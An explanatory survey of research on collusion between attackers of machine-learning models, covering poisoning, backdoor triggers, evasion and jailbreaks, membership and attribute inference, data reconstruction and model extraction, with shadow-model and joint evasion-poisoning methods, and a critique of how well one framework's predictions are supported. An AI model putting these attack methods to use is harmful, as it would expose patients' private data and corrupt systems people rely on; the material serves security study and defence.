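# How attackers' goals, knowledge and capabilities shape collusion in attacks on machine learning

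## What describes an attacker, and what counts as collusion?

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of hand-written rules. A training algorithm adjusts a model's parameters, often millions of numbers, until the model's outputs fit the training data. The trained model can then process new inputs. Because the examples determine the model's behaviour, attackers can exploit it in ways that don't work on ordinary software. They can tamper with the examples, craft inputs that the model gets wrong, or use the model's outputs to infer its training data. Researchers call the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning.

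*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists a few of these attacks that happened outside laboratories. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to spoil Gmail's spam filter. Such incidents can involve many people, but researchers usually model a lone attacker with one goal. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey paper), Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) offer what they describe as the first framework for attackers who help each other. To say who could help whom, they first need a precise way to describe one attacker.

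### Who could attack, and from where

Suppose a company wants a model that recommends drug doses for heart patients. Clinics own the patient records, so they are the data owners. A data provider collects the records, cleans them and splits them into a training set and a test set. A code provider supplies the software libraries, and a model provider supplies the architecture (the model's layout) or a pre-trained model to start from. The trainer uses all of these to train the model. The company, as model owner, checks the model on the test set and passes it to a service provider, who runs it on a server. Hospitals then send queries as clients.

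Duddu and colleagues describe what a dishonest party could do in each of these eight positions. A data owner or data provider can insert bad records into the training set. A code provider can hide malicious code in a library, a model provider can share a pre-trained model with a hidden flaw, and a trainer can tamper with the training configuration. The model owner can alter the finished model. The service provider can also serve an altered version, or use its position to infer private facts about the training data. Clients can only query the model, but queries are enough for most privacy attacks and for copying the model. A client who downloads an openly published model already has a copy and can query it locally without limit.

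One organisation may fill several positions. Vassilev and colleagues point out that with generative models (those that produce text or images), it is more often different organisations that collect the data, train the model and build the applications.

### The attacks

Attackers mount the first attack below during training, and usually mount the others against the finished model.

- Poisoning puts malicious records into the training data. A clinic could submit invented patients who thrive on a dangerous dose. In the variant called a backdoor, the poisoned records share a trigger, such as a small white square in the corner of an image, and the finished model behaves normally until an input contains that trigger.
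- Evasion alters an input so that the model gives a wrong or forbidden output. For an image x, the attacker looks for a small change δ, with its size ‖δ‖ capped at some ε, that makes the model's error on x + δ as large as possible. A few marks on a stop sign can turn it into a speed limit sign for a car's camera. With chatbots the equivalent is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the model's restrictions.
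- Membership inference finds out whether a given record was in the training data. If everyone in the dosing data had heart disease, a "yes" reveals a diagnosis.
- Attribute inference finds out a hidden sensitive attribute of a record, for example a person's ethnicity from a model that somebody trained to recognise eye colour.
- Distribution inference finds out an overall property of the training data, such as whether 10% or 90% of the patients were men.
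- Data reconstruction recovers training records themselves. A language model may complete the opening of a memorised text with a real person's email address. Attackers can also work from gradients, the correction signals that a training algorithm computes from the records.
- Model extraction builds a working copy of a model from its answers to queries.

Researchers use the term "attribute inference" differently. Vassilev and colleagues apply it to attacks on a record in the training data whose other features the attacker partly knows. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, run the attack on any chosen input, using the model's internal representation of that input. The second kind of attack can succeed without exposing anyone in the training data, so results reported as attribute inference can describe quite different harms.

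Duddu and colleagues also include discriminatory behaviour, meaning a gap in the model's accuracy or error rates between demographic groups. A model can have such a gap without any attacker, but they fit it into the framework by imagining someone who measures the gap after a poisoner has widened it.

### Rehearsing an attack and scoring it

Several of these attacks have an awkward starting point. To learn what a "member" looks like from the outside, the attacker would need to know some members, which is the very thing the attack should reveal. The usual way round this is a shadow model, a stand-in that the attacker trains to imitate the target. Liu and colleagues describe the procedure for membership inference:

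1. The attacker gathers auxiliary data, meaning data for preparing the attack, from the same distribution as the target's training data, and splits it in two.
2. The attacker trains a shadow model on one part, mostly with the same architecture as the target.
3. The attacker queries the shadow model with both parts and labels each output "member" or "non-member". For the shadow model the attacker knows the truth.
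4. The attacker trains a small classifier to tell the two kinds of output apart.
5. The attacker queries the real target with the record of interest and runs the answer through the classifier.

All of this rests on the shadow model resembling the target. A poor imitation teaches the classifier the wrong signs.

In the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), the attacker trains many shadow models, some with the record of interest and some without it, and fits a normal distribution to each group's scores for that record. The attacker then compares how well the two distributions explain the target's own score s, using the ratio p(s | record in) / p(s | record out). A high ratio suggests that the record was in the target's training data. For distribution inference, the shadow models differ instead in the makeup of their training data. In one experiment, Duddu and colleagues trained 64 shadow models at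 one sex ratio and 64 at another, then used a classifier to decide which group the target resembled. A stand-in model obtained by model extraction, which trains it on the target's own answers, is called a surrogate.

Accuracy can be a misleading score for membership inference. Suppose two attacks are tested on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The first labels 600 of the members and 400 of the non-members as members, so its accuracy is 60%, and only 60% of the people it labels as members really are. The second labels only 50 members and one non-member as members. Its accuracy is about 52%, but 50 of those 51 labels are right, and those 50 people have a real privacy problem.

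The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate captures this difference. It is the share of real members that an attack identifies while wrongly accusing very few non-members. The cautious attack scores 5% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Blind guessing would score only 0.1% there, since a guesser accuses members and non-members equally often, so even a small percentage on this measure can matter. Duddu and colleagues set the false-positive rate at 1%, which allows ten false accusations in their test set of 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. With so few allowed, a handful of records can change the score.

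Researchers measure other attacks differently. For a stolen model, they report accuracy on test data and fidelity, the percentage of inputs on which the copy and the original agree. A copy that repeats the original's mistakes can have higher fidelity than accuracy. In distribution inference, an attacker choosing between two candidate ratios would get 50% accuracy by guessing. For attribute inference, Duddu and colleagues use the area under the curve (AUC). For a yes-or-no attribute, this is the chance that the attack ranks a random person who has the attribute above a random person who does not. Guessing gives an AUC of 50% too.

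### The seven-part profile

Duddu and colleagues write an attacker's profile as a tuple of seven sets:

TM = (Obj, Role, Cap, Opt, K_M, I, K_D)

In order, these are the attacker's goal, role, freedom to deviate, use of feedback, knowledge of the model, query allowance and knowledge of the data. Each entry is a set, so one attacker can have two roles or two goals.

An honest-but-curious attacker follows the procedure for its role but uses all the information that role gives access to, while a malicious attacker can also depart from the procedure. The label doesn't depend on motive, so a client who sends ordinary queries and studies the answers to expose patients is still honest-but-curious.

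An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's outputs. Grey-box access adds the architecture and training configuration, and white-box access adds the parameters. Black-box and grey-box attacks also depend on how much of each output the attacker gets, which may be only the final label, the scores of the top few classes, or the scores of all classes.

Knowledge of the data has two parts: how much the auxiliary data overlaps the training data, and whether the attacker has true labels to test the attack against ("non-blind") or not ("blind").

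Here is the profile for two people who might attack the dosing model. The entries follow the minimum that Duddu and colleagues set for each attack, except for the client's query budget and full scores, which are assumptions about the service.

| Part of the profile | Possible values | Clinic contributing records | Client paying per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Any of the eight positions | Data owner | Client |
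| Goal | Any of the attacks above | Poisoning | Membership inference |
| Freedom to deviate | Honest-but-curious, malicious | Malicious | Honest-but-curious |
| Use of feedback | Non-adaptive, adaptive | Non-adaptive | Non-adaptive |
| Knowledge of the model | None, black-box, grey-box, white-box | None | Black-box, all scores |
| Query allowance | None, one, a fixed number k, unlimited | None | A fixed number k |
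| Knowledge of the data | None, or no, partial or full overlap; blind or non-blind | Partial overlap (its own records), blind | No overlap, blind |

The client in the table has more than membership inference strictly needs. Duddu and colleagues put the minimum for that attack at one query and only a label, whereas model extraction takes at least k queries. More strikingly, the two profiles share little, since the clinic can change what the model learns but never sees the model, while the client sees the model's answers but cannot change the data.

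"Adaptive" has two meanings in this literature. For Duddu and colleagues, an adaptive attacker changes later queries in response to earlier answers, while a non-adaptive one fixes the queries in advance or tunes them without feedback from the target. Much of the machine-learning literature instead uses the word for an attacker who knows which defence is in place. Duddu and colleagues assume that knowledge by default, as security researchers usually do, and call an attacker without it naïve. Vassilev and colleagues use both senses in the NIST taxonomy. They define adaptive attacks by knowledge of the mitigations, but also call a jailbreak adaptive when it builds up over several turns of conversation. So a claim that a defence survives "adaptive attackers" may not cover attackers who learn from feedback.

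Vassilev and colleagues' scheme sorts attacks by the kind of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Its goals are broader than the other scheme's. They are making the system unavailable, making it misbehave, breaching privacy and, for generative models, enabling misuse. In place of roles, the scheme lists things an attacker might control, such as training data, source code or the model itself. This covers some details the seven-part profile leaves out, such as whether a poisoner can choose the labels of the poisoned records and whether an attacker controls the documents or web pages that a generative model reads while answering. None of the eight roles clearly fits someone who plants such a page, though data owner comes closest.

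The seven-part profile's treatment of knowledge seems better suited to studying collusion. White-box access in the NIST taxonomy includes the training data, so an attacker who has the parameters but not the data counts as grey-box. Duddu and colleagues would call the same attacker white-box and record the missing data separately. That separation is useful when there are two attackers, since one may know the model and the other the data.

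Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of evasion attacks on image classifiers, divide knowledge even more finely, into information about the model, the data, the training process and the defence. They also say that one piece of information dominates another if, roughly, the attacker can compute the second from the first. A full list of scores dominates the label, because the label is just the class with the highest score. Neither the architecture nor a sample of the training data dominates the other, so an attacker who has both knows more than one who has only one of them. Fenaux and Kerschbaum consider a single attacker, but the same test works for a pair. An attacker learns nothing from a partner whose information it could already compute.

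The seven parts don't include computing power, which seems like a real omission. Vassilev and colleagues note that the original shadow-model technique trained thousands of models and generally takes a lot of computation, so two clients with identical profiles may differ widely in which attacks they can try.

### What counts as collusion

Collusion is explicit coordination in which one party's attack or resources make another party's attack succeed more often or need fewer resources. Duddu and colleagues define it slightly more narrowly, as attackers coordinating to carry out one attack and use its outcome to improve another. Both definitions exclude coincidence. If a clinic poisons the dosing data out of spite and a stranger later finds the patients easier to identify, the two have not colluded, because they did not coordinate.

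One person combining several attacks doesn't count as collusion either. Liu and colleagues call these combinations "attack compositions". In one, the attacker uses distribution inference to learn how imbalanced the training data is, then balances the auxiliary data for attribute inference accordingly. Duddu and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence for collusion. They are reasonable evidence that the technique would work, since the information is equally useful whoever collected it. But a lone attacker doesn't have to find a partner, trust the partner's results or agree on a price, so the experiments cannot show whether two people would manage to do so.

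Collusion takes three forms. In train-test collusion, an attacker who influences training helps one who attacks the finished model. For example, the clinic in the table could submit records designed to make the model respond more distinctively to the patients it was trained on, which would make membership inference easier for the client in the table. Duddu and colleagues found 28 papers that fit this pattern.

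In test-time collusion, one attacker of a trained model passes what it learned to another. Duddu and colleagues, who found 12 papers of this kind, give the example of an evasion attacker with black-box access who sends a model altered inputs until one fools it. The attacker usually discards the failed inputs and the model's answers to them, but a model thief needs such pairs to train a copy. The evasion attacker could sell the pairs to the thief, or the two could split the cost of the queries from the start.

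Duddu and colleagues offer this example as an illustration and did not test it. The value of the leftovers probably depends on how the evasion attacker works. A thief can learn a lot about the model's behaviour near one photograph from a thousand variations on it, but little about its behaviour elsewhere. An attacker who works on thousands of different photographs would have more useful leftovers to sell.

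In a pooled attack, many participants, accounts or copy-holders carry out parts of the same attack. A group of clients might divide a long series of extraction queries among their accounts so that no single account looks suspicious. Pooled attacks can also target federated learning, where many clients train one model by sending updates to a server that combines them. Vassilev and colleagues report that attacks meant to ruin such a model's accuracy usually require control of a large percentage of the clients. It can be hard to tell from outside whether a pool is a conspiracy or one person with many accounts, and the server receives the same updates in both cases.

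The 2026 framework covers train-test and test-time collusion but not pooled attacks. *Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2026), a plain-language summary by the research group SSG, has the same scope but uses the names "train-inference" and "inference-time" collusion. Duddu and colleagues extend their method beyond two attackers, either by letting one attacker help several others or by chaining attackers so that each helps the next. In both cases, they still check one pair at a time for whether the outcome of one attack supplies something that a different attack needs. The method therefore doesn't cover a hundred accounts that each send one percent of the queries for the same attack.

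## How can one attack help another, and when is the help not needed?

A successful attack changes something that other attackers can use. Poisoning changes how the model behaves, and an attack on the finished model changes what the attacker knows. Duddu and colleagues built their 2026 framework on this observation. They list seven enabling factors, which are properties of the data, the model or an attacker's knowledge that one attack changes and another depends on. They judge whether two attackers could gain from colluding by checking whether their attacks share a factor.

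Below, the "helper" is the attacker who goes first, and the "recipient" is the attacker who uses the result.

### What a poisoner can change

Three of the factors come from an earlier survey by Duddu and colleagues, *Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (2023). There they wanted to explain why protecting a model against one attack often exposes it to another, and they conjectured that overfitting and memorisation lie behind most of these side effects. A model overfits when it does much better on its training data than on new data. Memorisation concerns a single record, with input x and correct label y:

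mem = P(model answers y for x, if trained with the record) − P(model answers y for x, if trained without it)

A value near one means the model gets the record right only because it trained on that record. In the drug-dosing example, a patient with an ordinary heart condition would score near zero, because the model could learn the right dose from similar patients.

The 2023 survey lists ten factors that affect overfitting and memorisation. For the framework, the researchers kept three that a poisoner can plausibly control:

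- Tail length. Many datasets have a few classes with lots of records and a "tail" of classes with very few. Models tend to memorise the rare records, since they have little else to learn those classes from. A poisoner can lengthen the tail by adding unusual records, such as invented patients with a very rare heart defect.
- Differences between datasets. A model may be more confident on records from its training data than on other records. Two models may also behave differently because one trained on 10% men and the other on 90%. The framework treats both as one factor.
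- Differences between subgroups. A model may behave differently for men and women, for example.

They left out the size of the training set, the number of input attributes and the model's capacity (roughly, how many parameters it has) because they expect someone would notice if an attacker changed these. That seems right for a clinic that contributes records, but it's less convincing for a dishonest trainer, whom they also count as a possible poisoner, because the trainer controls the training configuration.

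### What attackers of a finished model can pass on

The other four factors describe what an attacker knows, and are new in the 2026 framework.

Auxiliary data is more useful when it overlaps more with the training data. Membership inference and data reconstruction both reveal training records, which another attacker can add to their auxiliary data. Evasion produces altered inputs close to the model's decision boundary, and these could help a shadow model reproduce that boundary.

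Auxiliary data can also be more or less similar in distribution to the training data. Distribution inference reveals the makeup of the training data directly. An attacker can also learn it indirectly by running attribute inference on many people and counting the answers, but those people have to be a random sample from the training data.

The last two factors are how closely the shadow model resembles the target in function (whether it gives the same answers) and in architecture. Model extraction can increase both kinds of resemblance. The table below combines the relations that Duddu and colleagues collected from earlier research.

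| Factor | Attacks that raise it | Attacks that work better when it rises |
|---|---|---|
| Longer tail | Poisoning | Evasion, membership inference, attribute inference, distribution inference, data reconstruction, discriminatory behaviour. Model extraction works worse. |
| Sharper differences between datasets | Poisoning | Membership inference, distribution inference, data reconstruction |
| Sharper differences between subgroups | Poisoning | Attribute inference, distribution inference, data reconstruction, discriminatory behaviour |
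| Better auxiliary data | Evasion, membership inference, data reconstruction | Evasion, membership inference, attribute inference, distribution inference, data reconstruction, model extraction |
| Auxiliary data closer in distribution | Attribute inference, distribution inference | Evasion, membership inference, attribute inference, data reconstruction, model extraction |
| Shadow model closer in function | Model extraction | Evasion, membership inference, attribute inference, distribution inference, data reconstruction |
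| Shadow model closer in architecture | Model extraction | Evasion, membership inference, attribute inference, distribution inference, data reconstruction |

Model extraction works less well when the data has a long tail of rare classes, because the target model may learn those classes badly and a copy trained on its outputs will then learn them even worse.

Some of these relations have good independent support. For example, better auxiliary data helps an attacker copy a model. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) tested 180 variants of model extraction against each of three image classifiers. One comparison used 45,000 queries to a ResNet-34, a common image-recognition network. The copy agreed with the target on 93.4% of test images when the queries were the target's own training images, 89.6% when they came from a similar collection, and 77.3% when they were synthetic.

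Using the target's architecture does not always produce a closer copy. With only 1,000 queries, a copy built as the smaller ResNet-18 agreed with the same target on 82.5% of images, while a copy with the target's own architecture agreed on 78.7%. With 45,000 queries, the two were level. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that attackers should choose an architecture to suit their data instead of imitating the target's. The last two factors in the table can therefore diverge. A thief who can make only a few queries, and who copies the target's architecture after learning it from a partner, may get a model that resembles the target less in function.

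### The matching rule

Duddu and colleagues apply the framework by comparing what the helper's attack changes with what the recipient's attack depends on. Suppose one client of the dosing model has extracted a copy of it, and another client wants to find out whether a particular patient was in the training data.

1. Find the factors that the helper's attack changes. Model extraction makes a shadow model closer to the target in function and in architecture.
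2. Find the factors that the recipient's attack depends on. Membership inference depends on all four of the knowledge factors.
3. Compare the directions of the factors that appear in both lists. Extraction raises the function and architecture factors, and membership inference works better when they rise, so the arrows are aligned and the answer is "yes".

If the arrows point in opposite directions, the answer is "no", meaning that collusion is unlikely to help. For example, poisoning and model extraction share only the tail-length factor, and poisoning lengthens the tail, which makes extraction work worse. If two attacks have no factor in common, the rule does not apply.

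Duddu and colleagues describe this as a guideline that relies on expert judgement, because they think the factors interact in ways too poorly understood for an exact algorithm. The guideline has no rule, for example, for cases where one shared factor helps the recipient and another does harm. It also doesn't indicate how large the benefit will be.

### When the recipient already has what the helper offers

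So far, the rule assumes that each attacker has only the minimum needed for their own attack. Real attackers may have more, so Duddu and colleagues refine the rule to count only the factors that the recipient still lacks.

R is the set of factors that the helper's attack raises, D is the set that the recipient's attack depends on, and H is the set that the recipient already has. The original rule is to look for aligned factors in R ∩ D. The refined rule is to look in R ∩ (D \ H), where D \ H is the set of factors in D but not in H.

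For the model thief and the membership attacker, R ∩ D contains function and architecture. If the membership attacker has white-box access, H contains both too, so R ∩ (D \ H) is empty and the thief cannot help. Grey-box access gives the membership attacker only the architecture, so the thief is less useful but can still supply the function.

White-box access doesn't give the membership attacker any patient records, though, so a partner who has reconstructed some training records still has something to offer. A recipient whose auxiliary data fully overlaps the training data doesn't need partners who offer better data or a better idea of its distribution, but one with only black-box access could still use a stolen copy of the model. Partial overlap only reduces the need for such data or knowledge.

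With full overlap, a membership attacker who knows they have the entire training set can look the patient up, so they need neither a partner nor an attack. The refinement makes more practical sense for goals such as evasion or model extraction, which an attacker might still pursue with all the data.

Strengthening the helper has the opposite effect, because a membership attacker with white-box access, richer outputs or more queries can identify training records more accurately and so pass on better auxiliary data. White-box access therefore makes a client more useful as a helper but less in need of help itself. Duddu and colleagues expect that, in general, the potential for collusion rises with the first attacker's strength and falls with the second's.

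This asymmetry applies to test-time collusion. A poisoner changes the model, and a client can't lengthen the tail of a dataset after training, however much it knows. Duddu and colleagues' table of redundant partners therefore contains only attackers of trained models. A strong client may need a poisoner less because it can succeed alone, but it can't do what the poisoner does.

The asymmetry is plausible, but they didn't measure it. They based the tables on attacker profiles on the literature on single attacks, and none of their experiments compares recipients with and without white-box access or full overlap. There are also at least three reasons to expect exceptions.

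An attacker may be too weak to use a partner's help. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, attribute inference used the target model's internal representation of each image, which requires white-box access. An attacker who could see only the model's outputs could not run that version of the attack, so a partner's estimate of the training distribution would not help with it. A partner's help may therefore become more valuable as the recipient gets stronger, and then less valuable as the recipient gets stronger still.

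The recipient may also be able to run the helper's attack itself. White-box access makes data reconstruction easier, so a white-box client might reconstruct the records instead of getting them from the helper. The refined rule doesn't account for this because it is based on what the recipient already has, not what it could easily get. In such cases, the need for a partner would fall faster than the tables suggest.

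Finally, the categories in the profile are broad. For model extraction, Duddu and colleagues mark a fixed number of queries, k, as the minimum and show no benefit from more. But k could be 1,000 or 45,000, and in one comparison by Oliynyk and colleagues, raising the query budget from 1,000 to 45,000 increased the copy's agreement with the target from 50% to 91%. Two helpers with the same profile could therefore offer copies of very different quality.

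Liu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that help matters most to attackers who are missing something. When they used distribution inference to improve attribute inference, accuracy rose from 91.1% to 92.9% against one type of network and from 50.0% to 89.4% against another trained on the same images. A partner probably helps less than the second gain suggests. The unaided attack there had an F1 score (which combines precision with the share of positives found) of 0.667. On a balanced yes-or-no test, an attacker would get that score and 50% accuracy by answering "yes" for everyone. A competent attacker would likely notice this and try to fix it before looking for a partner.

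### How well does the rule predict?

Duddu and colleagues apply the rule to seven pairs in which a poisoner helps another attacker, and to 30 pairs of attacks on finished models. The answer is "yes" for six of the seven and all 30 of the others.

The rule has had little chance to fail, because 36 of the 37 answers are the same. Every arrow in the test-time table points up, so a "no" was impossible for any of those 30 pairs. In the two tables that relate attacks to factors, the only arrow that points down is the one for model extraction and tail length. Answering "yes" every time, without considering the factors, would have matched the rule in all but one case.

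It is also unsurprising that the rule fits earlier research. Duddu and colleagues searched for papers using phrases of the form "poisoning increases" followed by the name of another attack, and similar phrases for test-time pairs, which finds combinations that worked. Researchers who tried a combination that failed may not have published the result, and their papers would have been harder to find if they had. Some of the evidence is also used twice, since four of the five papers cited for poisoning's effects on the three training factors are among the 28 papers that the rule is then supposed to explain.

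New experiments are a better test of the rule. Duddu and colleagues ran five: poisoning followed by extraction, extraction followed by distribution inference, and reconstruction followed by each of three inference attacks. They report that all five results agreed with the rule. However, the rule predicted "yes" for four of them, so always answering "yes" would have been right four times out of five.

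SSG writes in its plain-language summary that the guideline "accurately predicts new ones", meaning new cases of collusion. That claim is stronger than the paper supports. In it, Duddu and colleagues call the guideline a heuristic based on correlations, not established causes, and accept that five case studies can't show how well it works in general. They also don't claim that their list of factors is complete. Their evidence from earlier papers covers several kinds of data and model, including generative models, but their own experiments use only image classifiers. They exclude some attacks that researchers have studied too little, such as inferring a model's architecture from the electrical behaviour of the hardware.

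#### Problems inside the tables

One of the 36 "yes" answers doesn't follow from the framework's tables. Duddu and colleagues say that attribute inference can help distribution inference by bringing the auxiliary data closer in distribution to the training data. But their table of dependencies doesn't link distribution inference to that factor. The two attacks therefore have no factor in common, and under their stated rule the pair should be left without an answer. Duddu and colleagues also write that they came across no such pairs.

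The missing entry may be an oversight, since distribution inference does use shadow models. It may also be missing because one attack can make the other unnecessary. An attacker who has inferred the sex of each patient in a representative sample can get the sex ratio by counting, without using distribution inference.

A different inconsistency affects poisoning followed by distribution inference. One table attributes the benefit to a longer tail and sharper differences between subgroups, but the accompanying text refers to datasets instead of subgroups. The table of dependencies lists all three factors and cites the 2023 survey for the subgroup entry, but that survey connects distribution inference to differences between datasets, not subgroups.

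The text is probably right here, because models trained on different mixtures of people can differ even if each one treats men and women equally well. The answer is "yes" either way, but a defender could draw the wrong conclusion. Duddu and colleagues suggest fairness constraints to reduce differences between subgroups. If the differences between datasets matter instead, such constraints might do little against this pair of attacks.

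A similar problem arises because "differences between datasets" covers two things. Poisoning that makes one patient's record stand out helps membership inference, but it doesn't necessarily reveal whether most patients were men. The rule would still count this factor as shared by membership inference and distribution inference.

#### The single "no"

The only negative answer depends on the claim that a longer tail makes model extraction harder. Duddu and colleagues present the table of training factors as reproduced from the 2023 survey, but the survey's list links model extraction only to the target's capacity. Elsewhere, the survey gives a more general reason to expect extraction to be harder. A target that overfits or memorises is less accurate, so it gives the attacker worse labels to learn from.

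This reason fits Oliynyk and colleagues' results better than tail length does. Their best copies reproduced about 95% to 98% of the target's correct answers, but only 21% to 51% of its mistakes. A target that makes more mistakes is therefore harder to copy, whatever caused them. The poisoned targets in the 2026 experiment were less accurate than the clean ones, so that experiment can't separate the effect of a longer tail from that of a general loss of accuracy, and the "no" could be correct for a different reason.

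#### Help that works in other ways

Liu and colleagues tested four of the test-time pairs. They distinguish help in preparing an attack, help during it, and help in interpreting its results. The framework's four knowledge factors all concern preparation, since they describe better data or a better stand-in for the target, but most of the help that Liu and colleagues measured came during the attack or afterwards.

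Evasion helped membership inference by showing how far the attacker had to change an image before the model changed its answer. The altered images themselves didn't serve as auxiliary data. Earlier researchers had found that this distance tends to differ between members and non-members. Liu and colleagues gave it to the membership classifier as an extra input, and in one setting accuracy rose from 66.4% to 85.1%. They also used the distance to improve distribution inference.

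Distribution inference helped membership inference only after the attack, by adjusting each record's score according to how common its group was in the training data. The gain was small. In one of the better cases, accuracy rose from 63.1% to 66.9%, and the true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate rose from zero to 0.2%. The matching rule gives the same "yes" for this result as for the much larger gain from evasion.

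Even when one attack did help another during preparation, the help worked differently. Liu and colleagues balanced the auxiliary data for attribute inference, which moved it away from the training data's distribution rather than closer to it.

The refined rule can be wrong about when a partner is redundant if the framework identifies the wrong factor. In another of Liu and colleagues' tests, the membership attacker already had white-box access and part of the training data. Under the refined rule, this partial overlap should reduce what evasion can contribute. Yet adding the distance signal raised accuracy from 54.4% to 74.3%, and the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% from 0.1% to 49%. An attacker can have the model and much of the data without having computed those distances, although a white-box attacker could compute them without a partner.

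An attack that helps another against an undefended model can hinder it against a defended one. Without a defence, evasion improved distribution inference in all nine combinations of dataset and network. Liu and colleagues also trained one of the networks with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much any one record can change the model. Evasion still helped a little on one of the three datasets, but on the other two it made distribution inference worse at every noise level tested. In the most striking case, distribution inference was correct for 89 of 100 models without evasion and 61 with it.

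Those two datasets are unusual because the noise had also made the models very inaccurate. Liu and colleagues write that noise in these models' outputs obscures the effect of differential privacy and makes the evaluation less consistent. Even so, the matching rule gives "yes" for this pair regardless of the defence, because the rule does not include the state of the target.

### Chains of attackers

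Duddu and colleagues handle larger groups by checking one pair at a time, which can miss conflicts. According to the same tables, a poisoner who lengthens the tail to help a membership attacker would make things harder for a model thief in the same group. The answer for each pair would be correct, but the poisoner would still have to choose which attacker to help.

Testing each link in a chain of attacks separately can miss that the chain as a whole gains very little. Liu and colleagues tested a chain in which evasion helped distribution inference, which in turn helped attribute inference. Adding evasion raised the accuracy of distribution inference from 89% to 96% on one network. But attribute inference, the last attack in the chain, was 89.4% accurate with help from distribution inference alone and 90.1% accurate when evasion was added.

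Across nine combinations of dataset and network, adding evasion changed the final accuracy by between −1.8 and +1.7 percentage points, and lowered it in three. In a similar chain ending in membership inference, that final attack was 63.0% accurate alone, 64.7% with help from distribution inference, and 65.2% with help from both.

Liu and colleagues explain that the last attack used the confidence of the distribution inference, which was about the same with or without evasion. With 1,000 shadow models, that confidence was already above 95%, so the extra attacker could add almost nothing. A chain might gain more if the attacker in the middle could train only a few shadow models, since evasion saved training at least 300 extra ones in the same experiments.

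Duddu and colleagues also describe collusion over several rounds, in which the helper adjusts its attack after hearing how well the recipient did. They expect the benefit to grow with each round, but didn't test this. Two clients would need more queries for each extra round. A poisoner would each time have to get new records into the data and wait for somebody to retrain the model.

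## When do two attackers' goals fit together?

Two attackers who share an enabling factor can still make poor partners if they want different things from the same model. Suppose the clinic in the dosing example wants the company's model to fail, and a client wants to steal a copy that works. If the clinic succeeds, the client ends up with a copy of a bad model, and a more capable clinic would make that copy even worse.

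The matching rule tends to hide this. Duddu and colleagues list poisoning and backdoors as separate goals in an attacker's profile, but merge them in the tables they use for matching. The rule therefore gives the same result for all poisoners, whatever they are trying to do to the model.

### What a poisoner wants from the model

Poisoners can have at least four aims. The table below combines the relations Duddu and colleagues collected with some reasoning about what each later attacker needs.

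| Poisoner's aim | Who gains later | Who loses later |
|---|---|---|
| Wreck accuracy | A rival who wants the service to fail | Model thieves, and anyone who needs the model to stay in use |
| Plant a backdoor | An evasion attacker who knows the trigger | Possibly other backdoor attackers |
| Leak private data | Attackers who infer or reconstruct private data | Probably model thieves |
| Worsen unfairness | Someone who wants to expose the gap, and perhaps attribute inference attackers | Model thieves who need the copy to work for the neglected group |

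An attacker who wrecks a model's accuracy helps few other attackers. The company tests the dosing model before releasing it, so a severely damaged model may never reach the clients who planned to attack it. Evasion attackers also gain little, because they usually want a particular wrong answer for a particular input, and a model that makes more mistakes in general won't necessarily make that one.

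A backdoored model can pass those tests, and the poisoner can then give the trigger to anyone who wants to use it. That person needs no shadow model or auxiliary data, and a single query may be enough. A model thief should hardly notice the backdoor if the model's accuracy stays the same.

Poisoning can also make a model leak more about its training data, which helps clients who run inference attacks. If the poisoning does this by making the model memorise more, an attacker who is stealing the model may get a worse copy.

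Seven of the 28 papers that Duddu and colleagues found on train-test collusion are about poisoning that worsens unfairness. Calling this collusion is odd, because the harm occurs as soon as people use the model, and the supposed partner only measures it. A real partner might be a competitor who publishes the measurements. An attribute inference attacker could also benefit from the greater unfairness, and its goal would then be different from the poisoner's but compatible with it.

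### One goal, two means

Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, studied what happens when evasion and poisoning serve the same goal. Their attacker wants a model to put a chosen image in a chosen wrong class, and can change the image, the model or both. Large changes to the image are easier to spot, while large changes to the model cause more errors on other images. The attacker therefore limits both and looks for the best combination:

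min over θ in F_δ of E[ min over x in F_ε of ℓ(x, t; θ) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for the altered image and t for the wrong class. The loss ℓ is low when the model confidently predicts t, and E is the average over the images the attacker targets. F_ε contains the images close enough to the original, and F_δ contains the models that still behave almost normally on other inputs.

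Pang and colleagues solve this approximately by alternating between two steps:

1. Keep the model fixed and alter the image so that the model leans further towards the wrong class.
2. Keep the image fixed and retrain the model on the original training data mixed with copies of the altered image.

The process usually settles within 20 rounds. In tests on four sets of images, evasion and poisoning each made the other much more effective. For traffic signs, an attacker who combined them altered the image by only 5% of the amount that evasion alone needed. The combination also cut the errors on other images by nearly half, compared with poisoning alone.

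Combining evasion and poisoning also worked when neither was strong enough by itself. In one test on photographs of skin lesions, evasion alone, limited to a fifth of its usual change to the image, produced an average confidence of about 25% in the wrong diagnosis. Poisoning alone, limited to a fifth of its usual side effects, produced about 40%. The combined attack stayed within both limits and produced more than 80%.

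Pang and colleagues explain the effect geometrically. To make the model misclassify an unaltered image, a poisoner has to push the decision boundary outwards until it surrounds that image. The resulting bulge also takes in other inputs, which the model then misclassifies. If the evasion attacker moves the image partway towards the boundary, the bulge can be shorter.

In their simplified model, the volume of a shallow bulge in d dimensions is roughly proportional to its height raised to the power (d + 1)/2. In 20 dimensions, making the bulge 10% shorter would remove about two-thirds of its volume. The model predicts an even larger loss for images, which have thousands of dimensions, but real decision boundaries are much less regular than it assumes.

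In these experiments, a single attacker has both abilities. Two people could divide the work, but the poisoner would need to retrain the model repeatedly, which suits a model provider better than a clinic that contributes records. They would also have to agree on the image and the wrong class before the model's release.

It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from this coordination. In the comparisons above, Pang and colleagues ran evasion alone, poisoning alone and the jointly planned attack. They didn't test an evasion attacker who exploits an already poisoned model without having planned with the poisoner, which might produce some of the same gain.

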